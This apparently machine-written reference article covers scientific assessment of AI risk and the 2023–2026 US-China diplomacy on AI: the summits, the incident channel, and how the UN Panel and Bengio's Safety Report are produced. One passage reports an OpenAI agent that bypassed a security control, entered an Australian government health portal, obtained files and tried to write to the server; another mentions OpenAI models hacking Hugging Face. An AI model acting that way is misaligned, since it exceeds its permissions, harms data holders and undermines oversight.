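# Scientific assessment of AI risk and quiet diplomacy between governments

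## What scientific assessment and quiet diplomacy are

A scientific assessment is a formal review in which appointed experts tell governments what existing research shows and how certain it is. Quiet diplomacy is talks between governments whose content, and sometimes existence, the participants keep from the public. Governments now use both to deal with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers from many countries write the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and in February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed its own scientific panel. The United States and China opened official talks the same year. The White House named them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). People disagree about whether a formal assessment helps or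 hinders such talks, especially between rival governments.

### Frontier AI and the risks that governments discuss

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. When diplomats adopted the term in 2023, they meant models like OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. By then, the computing power used to train AI systems had grown 55-million-fold in a decade, according to Cuéllar (2023) in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*.

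Four dangers come up repeatedly. A capable model can find and exploit software flaws, which lets less skilled attackers carry out serious cyberattacks. It can also give someone with modest training the instructions for making a biological weapon. Developers may build a system that acts on its own towards goals nobody chose, and then be unable to stop or correct it. A military system that misreads sensor data may start a clash that neither side's commanders wanted.

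Cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control have been on the diplomatic agenda since the first AI summit. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues asked experts to rank catastrophic risks by severity, and the experts ranked military use highest. The ranking is better evidence of what worries specialists than of what is likely to happen. Armed forces seldom publish their tests, so a public review will have little information about the risk these experts considered most severe.

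### Scientific assessment

Most experience with scientific assessments comes from environmental policy. In 2007 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, compared eight assessment efforts on subjects such as the ozone layer, climate and biodiversity. It defined assessments as collective processes in which experts review, analyse and synthesise scientific knowledge to meet users' information needs. Unlike researchers reporting their own observations, assessors start with a question that bears on somebody's decision and try to agree on how far existing observations answer it. For example, a panel assessing AI and biological weapons would normally collect other people's trials of whether a chatbot helps novices in a laboratory, rather than run its own. It would then judge the quality of those trials and state how much confidence they support when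 taken together.

A safety test has a narrower scope than a scientific assessment. When an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tries to make a model write malicious code, the testers learn how that version of the model behaves under the test conditions. Assessors can use the result as one piece of evidence among many if they are given access to it.

Intelligence estimates more closely resemble scientific assessments, because intelligence analysts also weigh incomplete evidence and state how confident they are in their conclusions. But they write for their own government and may rely on secret sources, so other governments cannot check their work. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define assessments as formal efforts to make selected knowledge publicly available in a form useful for decisions.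 They included the word "publicly" to exclude technical advice that experts give decision makers in private. By that definition, a classified briefing on Chinese or American AI is not an assessment, however rigorous it is.

An assessment is a process as well as a report. Clark and colleagues began by studying the content of assessment reports, but concluded that in almost every case the content didn't explain an assessment's influence. The influence seemed to come from the long process around the report, in which scientists and officials argued, explained things to one another and learned. If Clark and colleagues are right, an assessment already resembles a negotiation in some ways before any diplomat reads the text.

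### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Governments have ignored many assessments. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, use three properties to explain these failures. An assessment is salient if it is relevant to a choice its readers face and reaches them while the choice is still open. It is credible if they find it scientifically sound. It is legitimate if they believe the process was unbiased and took their own concerns into account.

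The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 lacked salience because its intended audience, the parties to the UN biodiversity treaty, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored its findings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, faced early challenges to its legitimacy because participants from developing countries objected that it included too few scientists and viewpoints from those countries.

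Cash and colleagues treat all three properties as judgments made by an audience, so an American official and a Chinese one can read the same page and rate it differently. Few officials can check the science themselves, so they rely on signs such as who took part, whether interests seemed to steer the process, and whether the organisation has been right before. Each property has a threshold, and readers dismiss an assessment that falls below any one of them, even if it is strong on the other two. Cash and colleagues do not try to say where the thresholds lie, which makes their scheme much easier to apply once an assessment has failed than beforehand.

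The usual way to make an assessment credible is to rely on peer-reviewed research, meaning work that other specialists have vetted before publication. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues pointed out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) that this makes assessments of AI less salient. The field moves so fast that researchers often publish important work without waiting for review, and much of the newest data on what frontier models can do belongs to the companies that build them. A panel that uses only peer-reviewed research may therefore give ministers a sound but outdated account. Including company data makes the findings more current, but readers then have to trust figures that competing firms chose to release. As a compromise, Bengio's team accepted some work that had not been peer-reviewed for the first edition of its report, but it had no means of taking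 in proprietary or classified data.

Such losses can be avoided. In southwest Nebraska, where farmers depend on a shrinking aquifer, a local water district let farmers and state managers choose the questions, such as how a cap on pumping would affect the rate of depletion, and left the modelling to federal and university scientists. Cash and colleagues judged that the resulting models were relevant, sound and fair enough for everyone involved. But the collaboration had been developing since the 1970s, and its participants were not rival governments.

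### Quiet diplomacy and its tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who sits at the table. Track 1 is talks between officials. American and Chinese envoys held talks of this kind in Geneva in May 2024, the first official meeting between the two governments devoted to AI. Track 2 is talks between private experts alone. At about the same time as the Geneva meeting, American and Chinese specialists with close government ties met in Thailand for what DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described as a deeper exchange than the official one. (Its reporter had the preview from people who took part.)

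Track 1.5 meetings mix officials with private experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that runs such meetings itself, cites the China–U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue as an example. Two American research organisations ran the dialogue in turn from 2004 to 2019, bringing think-tank experts and retired officials together with serving government and military officers.

Only Track 1 is strictly diplomacy between governments, since nobody in a Track 2 meeting can commit a state to anything. The unofficial tracks matter because they can keep a conversation going when official relations are bad, and ideas sometimes pass from them into official talks. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, for example, grew out of Track 2 discussions. William Perry, a former US defense secretary, defined Track 2 as a dialogue meant to fill the gap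 in official dialogue, according to *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, a page from NCAFP, an American foreign policy group that convenes such talks.

A meeting's track number does not indicate how secret it is. Many UN sessions are Track 1 and open to cameras. By contrast, staff of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023 without public announcement. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* relays the Financial Times report that later revealed the meetings. Ebner and colleagues prefer the term "informal diplomacy", which covers flexible channels that include companies and civil society, whether or not the talks are confidential.

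Privacy makes it easier for officials to admit a weakness or suggest a concession, because no domestic audience is listening. It also means that outsiders may be told little beyond stock phrases. After American and Chinese teams discussed AI in September 2026, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried the official description, "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", which could apply to almost any meeting that did not break down. Scientific assessors, by contrast, ask to be trusted on the ground that anyone can inspect their evidence, and negotiators who value privacy may not want to bring such a document into their talks.

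### The AI summits and the problem of 2024

The public side of AI diplomacy began in November 2023, when the British government hosted a summit of ministers, company heads and researchers at Bletchley Park, outside London. China took part alongside the United States and the European Union. Governments and leading companies backed safety tests of advanced models before release, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. The British government, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, also commissioned the report that Bengio chairs. An interim version was ready for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where a wider group of companies presented safety plans.

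That July, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held a private workshop on what should follow. Pouget and colleagues published the resulting paper in August. They asked how governments, international bodies and scientists could reach scientific agreement on AI's risks, and noted "surprisingly little public discussion of this question", even as governments and international bodies pursued quiet diplomacy. They also thought people underrated the difficulty. AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more deeply entangled with geopolitical tension and national strategic interests.

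Measurement is difficult partly because nobody systematically collects or publishes information on what current systems can do and what effects they have. Companies also keep much of the crucial data private for commercial reasons, and what scientists agree on changes as new models appear. Pouget and colleagues nonetheless held that shared scientific understanding had been a "necessary precondition" for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation, though it did not guarantee cooperation. They recommended two separate reports, one that governments would help to write and one that independent scientists would control.

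The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, bore out their warning about national interests. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus towards investment. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that the organisers relegated discussion of Bengio's newly finished report to a back room. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and both the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh had wanted the Bletchley agenda to continue and writes with evident disappointment. Still, the episode is hard to explain as a failure of credibility, because the hosts had other priorities and the report was not relevant to them. India was due to host the next summit in 2026.

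### Three views and four questions

One view, close to that of Pouget and colleagues, is that governments should reach a shared assessment of a danger before they try to agree on what to do about it. Otherwise they will struggle to agree, and each will suspect the other of inventing or hiding risks for advantage.

Others want governments to start with limited private exchanges and let shared science follow, if at all. Singer (2026), a Carnegie researcher who convenes Track 2 talks between American and Chinese experts, argued in May 2026 that there would never be a good time for AI diplomacy between the two countries, but that conditions were much better than in 2024. Singer also co-wrote the 2024 Carnegie–Oxford paper, so one person can evidently see merit in both approaches. In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials add the more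 self-interested argument that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can reason the same way, and either side may say less as a result.

The third view is that formal assessment threatens national interests. An authoritative public finding of danger creates pressure for limits, and limits may cause the leading country to lose its lead. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that when President Trump and President Xi agreed in September 2026 on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He has not explicitly made this argument against assessments. Clark and colleagues describe an academic counterpart to this view, a school of thought in international relations which holds that policymakers discount science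 from abroad, especially when security is at stake, because they believe other governments use information to manipulate them.

These views differ on four questions. Do agreed facts change what states do, or do states accept the facts that support what they have already decided to do? Should the text of an assessment be controlled by the scientists who can vouch for it or by the governments that have to deal with its consequences? Can experts provide evidence in time, when a new model may appear before they have finished assessing the last one? Can rivals share evidence if the most informative parts would reveal what their own systems can do?

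## What governments are now negotiating, and through which channels

By the end of November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to exchange views on AI, to warn each other about serious incidents, and to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They had announced no limits on how either country builds its models and no way for either to check what the other was doing. It took them three years to get this far, and for more than two of them they held no official talks on AI.

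### From Geneva to Beijing

The first attempt began in November 2023, when President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met outside San Francisco and agreed to set up government talks on AI, according to *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to a chronology in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

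An official from the White House National Security Council and an acting technology envoy from the State Department led the American side of the talks, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Chinese foreign ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge, supported by the ministries and agencies for science, planning, industry and the internet. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests from this difference that Washington seemed to want a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing seemed to treat the talks as one more way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated earlier talks on climate.

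Both governments called the Geneva meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024), but they never held a second one. Asia Society attributes the end of the channel mainly to its staffing, since neither the channel nor the State Department post survived the change of American administration. Staffing can't be the whole explanation, because Biden's officials stayed in office for eight months after the meeting without arranging another. The two governments' differing purposes may also have mattered.

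The one concrete result of the Biden years came when Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to CCTV, they also pledged to develop military uses of AI prudently and responsibly. Before the new dialogue began, Asia Society called the nuclear statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

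After that, Beijing and Washington held no official talks on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found this remarkable given how fast the technology was moving and how many incidents frontier systems were causing.

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to try again to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement on 19 May in reply to a question at a daily briefing. The official summary, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no date, agenda or list of participants for the talks. Officials did not meet for another four months.

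### The September agreement and its two texts

On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Their teams discussed AI during what China Daily described as consultations on economic and trade issues. Discussion of AI had moved from the security officials and diplomats who led the Geneva talks to the officials who negotiate tariffs. The change helps because the trade teams meet often and report to their presidents. But it also puts AI safety in the same negotiations as export controls on advanced chips, which Xi wanted Washington to loosen, and makes it easier for either side to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

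Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security and said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reports that he wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, such as runaway agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and slip out of control. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Calling it the first implies that the Geneva meeting belonged to a different process.

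Xi was in the United States on a state visit that week. Late on Friday 25 September the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council, its cabinet, released its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
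|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Agenda | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The most visible difference between the American and Chinese texts is the name. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", yet the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. CCTV reported that Trump signed an order on 29 September requiring the US government to drop the term "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" suggested something fake. The two texts almost certainly cover the same technology, since Trump's order only renames it. But researchers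 usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, so a literal reader might think the American text covers only machines that don't exist yet.

The two governments' formal passages on the agenda are nearly identical, but their other statements differ. Xi told Trump that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He wanted them to prevent misuse of AI and keep it under human control. Bessent had concentrated on the alert system. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. The word "benefits" may matter more to Beijing than to Washington, because it gives Chinese negotiators an opening to raise access to chips,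 though neither agenda passage mentions chips.

Neither passage mentions scientists or any joint review of evidence. Officials can bring technical advisers to a meeting without announcing it, but the agreement doesn't require them to consult the UN's scientific panel or Bengio's report, or to give reasons if they ignore both.

The summit also produced a promise to speed up work on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This work is separate from the AI channel, although a failure in a military AI system could fall under both.

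### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest account of the American plans on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to ChinaTechNews, he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways of keeping human judgment in command. Testing was the first agenda item that officials could not discuss seriously without scientists.

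Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they talked for an hour and had trade, Iran and farm exports to cover as well as AI. The main result on AI became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

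If it holds, the agreement goes well beyond Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Its scope is unclear because Bessent described it in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which would cover a drone choosing its own target. In the same answer he said that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which might not include a single drone strike. His remarks are also a much weaker basis than a joint text. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

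It is harder to establish whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. The Reuters report lists the trip's achievements as Bessent saw them, but mentions no separate session of officials on AI, exchange of testing methods or opening of the incident channel. Bessent had described the summit as the occasion for advancing the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation, or a meeting alongside it, as the promised round. The round may also have been delayed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the presidents agreed to establish such guardrails, but Bessent's account contains nothing so general, and the claim deserves little weight without a text to support it.

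In Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A few days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In the CNBC interview Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Even if that is true, a government that regards the other side's models as a threat will find it hard to discuss them as a shared problem.

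The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the governments have not published about the incident channel

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed to, but they have published almost none of its terms. The White House has not defined an incident. Bessent's original proposal covered threats to national security, but neither version of the September text includes that qualification. In his November speech, he referred to "serious" incidents. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody outside the talks knew how serious an incident had to be to trigger the channel, or what one side would have to tell the other.

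CCTV's report describes two events from 2026 that show how much depends on the definition. In June, a security control blocked an agent built by OpenAI that was collecting Australian medical data. The agent bypassed the control, entered a government health agency's data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. The model was American, but the government was neither American nor Chinese, so it is unclear whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing.

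In the second event, American forces on patrol were preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer looked more closely and found that an analyst had written the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CCTV took the story from the American network CNN. A defence ministry would be very reluctant to tell a rival about an error like this.

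EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements also did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A military duty officer, a treasury official and an engineer at an AI safety institute would each understand a different part of the message. The receiving government might have to reply, share technical details, hold back its own forces or do nothing. Bessent said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving "its models", which suggests that each government would report on systems made in its own country. It is unclear who would report on a Chinese model that an American company had downloaded and modified.

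Accounts differ on whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in early October that, as he understood it, the channel was already operating. A month later, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Such a channel can start quickly, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement in June 1963 and had the line working by August. But Bessent's account is more reliable because he was closer to the negotiations than Rudd.

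Some of this silence may be deliberate. If governments published a threshold, outsiders would learn exactly which failures those governments fear, and companies would learn which ones they could keep quiet about. But an observer can't tell whether a channel has confidential rules or no rules yet.

### Public refusals and private offers

In the week of the September summit, the American government was privately offering China an arrangement on AI while President Trump publicly dismissed such arrangements. Two days after the New York talks, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. On the morning of 24 September, he posted that he would discuss it with Xi but wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Hours later, standing next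 to Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Roytburg took this as an early sign that the administration's public position and private diplomacy did not fully match, but they conflict less than they seem to. Kratsios's distinction between dialogue and global governance allows Trump to reject international rules and still accept a telephone line to Beijing, because a warning about an accident does not restrict anyone in advance. Bessent's later plan to compare methods of pre-release model testing is harder to reconcile with keeping things as they are.

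Domestic audiences probably explain part of the gap. In the weeks before the summit, Trump had called fears of human extinction from AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media had dismissed similar warnings from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as scaremongering designed to help America. Private talks let both governments discuss the danger without retracting what they had told their own publics, that the warnings served the other side.

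### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

The public counterpart to these talks was a UN Security Council meeting the day before Trump and Xi met. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules.

Amodei proposed that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems for verifying one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg observed that this weakens the industry's usual argument that no company can slow down.

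Bessent's offer to China overlapped with only the last step of Amodei's plan, the alert system. The two governments took up that step first, between themselves, and left out the prohibitions and the verification. This order makes political sense because an alert requires neither side to give anything up. But without verification, each government must trust that the other's alerts are accurate and that its silence means there is nothing to report.

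Scientists took part in this meeting only as invited speakers. Bengio, who had also co-chaired the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Roytburg thought Xi's remarks the next day echoed this. The two are similar, but Xi did not need to get the idea from Bengio, because Beijing had endorsed human control over nuclear decisions two years earlier in Lima. Xi also left out the word "demonstrably". A leader can promise human control without giving anything up, but demonstrating it would require tests that other people accept.

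Other speakers distrusted the companies' proposals. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models and had been hacked by OpenAI's models that summer. He said his team tried to defend the company with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open model from China instead. He considered the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Pakistan's foreign minister wanted to retain human judgment, but warned against safety measures that deny technology to poorer countries.

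### Track 2 dialogues

The unofficial Track 2 meetings continued while no official talks were taking place. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has discussed AI and national security with the Tsinghua centre where Xiao works. Most participants are former officials, retired officers and policy scholars. They meet in private, and what they learn reaches governments mainly through personal contacts and published essays.

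The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, are closer to a scientific assessment. Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao are among the conveners. The participants are scientists, who meet in private and publish a joint statement afterward. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" for AI development, including one that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Chinese and Western researchers have therefore signed the same statements about AI's dangers. But they did not review the evidence systematically before signing, and an official who dislikes a statement can treat it as the opinion of some eminent people.

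### The network of AI safety institutes

Government scientists have their own channel, an international network of AI safety institutes and similar offices that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Staff at these offices compare testing methods and have tried out some tests together.

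This channel gives scientists a more formal role than any other between governments, because they do the work as public employees. The institutes publish some of their methods and results but withhold much of what they learn from companies' unreleased models, because companies grant access on that condition. A major limitation here is that China was not a founding member of the network. If Washington and Beijing exchange testing practices, the American institute would be an obvious participant, but it would need a separate arrangement with Chinese counterparts.

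### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026 China launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries. Pakistan was a founding member, but no major Western democracy joined, Roytburg reported. Beijing has presented the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies.

The organisation is public and has a declared membership, unlike the talks with Washington. Sharing technology does not require anyone to judge how dangerous it is, so scientists have no obvious role as assessors. The organisation may still affect the US–China dialogue. When Xi speaks to Trump about AI, he can now claim to speak for a group of countries that want more access to the technology, which would make it awkward for him to agree to safety measures that restrict that access.

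### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The newest proposal comes from Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which his office published on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

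The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike the network of institutes and the Chinese organisation. Washington and Beijing have so far discussed disclosing incidents only with each other, and disclosure through the G20 would extend this to many countries. Independent checks would need technical experts, but Burnham's outline leaves open who would appoint them and whether governments would have to heed them. The more immediate obstacle is that by September, as Stan reported, Washington had already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

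## How the two international assessments of AI risk are made

Governments can draw on two international scientific assessments of AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel) with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Governments cannot change the text of either assessment, but they influence both earlier, when they help to choose the experts and decide which subjects those experts may cover.

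### The mandates

The Safety Report began with the Bletchley summit of 2023. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, and two shorter updates that autumn, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. The current edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026. It is narrower than the 2025 report, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves many broader concerns to other assessments, including the UN Panel's.

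The UN Panel has a longer diplomatic history. Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, and a year later it recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Member states accepted both ideas in September 2024. The following August, the UN General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote. Under the resolution, the Panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and may add shorter briefs on particular themes.

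The Panel may not assess military AI. Diplomats tightened this restriction as they negotiated the resolution. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft from June 2025, used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the commitments in an earlier UN agreement. The United Nations draft of 17 July used it to limit the Panel's own activities, and the Assembly kept that wording. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) interpreted the restriction as also covering the misuse of chemical and biological technologies, to the extent that this concerns the military.

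Bengio and colleagues mention no such restriction on the Safety Report, but none of its risk chapters covers military AI either. Neither assessment therefore covers human involvement in military decisions that use AI, on which Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026.

### Who chooses the experts

More than 30 people write the Safety Report under Bengio. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria were the lead writers in 2026. Bengio and colleagues do not explain how they recruited the team. Governments nominate members of a separate Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on the draft. The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The list includes China but not the United States.

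The US government had no nominee, probably by its own choice, since it opposed the UN Panel in the same month. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton still helped write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that reviewed it. No Chinese company is listed among the reviewers, although two professors at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers. An American official could still object that the government had no nominee, and a Chinese official could object that no Chinese developer checked the draft.

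Choosing the UN Panel took more steps. Guterres issued an open call, as the resolution required, and more than 2,600 candidates came forward, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them, the Inquirer reported. Guterres then recommended 40 people. He had to weigh expertise, geography, gender and governments' nominations. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve.

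The Assembly appointed all 40 members of the Panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and asked for the recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so about three-fifths of the membership voted for the appointments.

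The Inquirer also quoted an American complaint about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The complaint has some basis, because although the Assembly set the criteria in advance and made them public, it played no part in reducing 2,600 candidates to 40, and it voted on the list as a whole.

The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity until 11 February 2029. They include two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, despite Washington's opposition, and two Chinese members, Jian Wang and Haitao Song. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the members elected Bengio, a Canadian, and Ressa. Two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are also senior advisers to Bengio's other report.

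### Conflicts of interest

Candidates for the UN Panel had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and those appointed must keep their disclosures up to date. As UN "experts on mission", they have promised not to take instructions from any government. But the UN General Assembly did not specify which interests would disqualify a candidate or require the UN to publish the disclosures.

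In February, before the Panel had met, Ukraine abstained because of the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Other members have commercial backgrounds too. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Fudan University. In its first report, the Panel credits Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models, with giving a "powerful impetus" to openly available AI. The same passage names American, European and Russian models, and nothing indicates that Wang wrote it. But without published disclosures, outsiders can't tell which members should not have worked on which passages.

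The British representative urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. The Panel's first report gives the number of its meetings but no rule for settling disagreements. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an article in which Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others argued that the report did not establish the Panel's independence.

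Bengio and colleagues list the affiliation of each writer and adviser, so readers can spot obvious interests. They describe no conflict-of-interest rule in their account of the process.

### What counts as evidence

Both teams review research done by others, and both accept papers that have not been peer reviewed and documents that AI companies publish about their own products. Bengio and colleagues mark these company documents with an asterisk, so readers can see how much a finding depends on them. The UN Panel does not mark them, and its references mix journal articles with company announcements and newspaper stories.

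The 2026 Safety Report uses evidence published before December 2025, about two months before the report came out. Outside organisations also helped create new material for it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies expert predictions, helped produce forecasts of AI capabilities, and the OECD supplied four scenarios for 2030. The UN Panel gives no cutoff date for evidence, but its latest sources are from June 2026, weeks before publication.

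Neither team has a right to see information that companies keep private. The UN Panel points out that even government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share, and that developers largely design those tests.

The two assessments share some people, and the UN Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its central points, including the evidence dilemma, which is the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. Agreement between the reports is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if two separate teams had reached the same conclusions. Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought that international meetings were converging on a common list of AI risks, partly because of these two reports.

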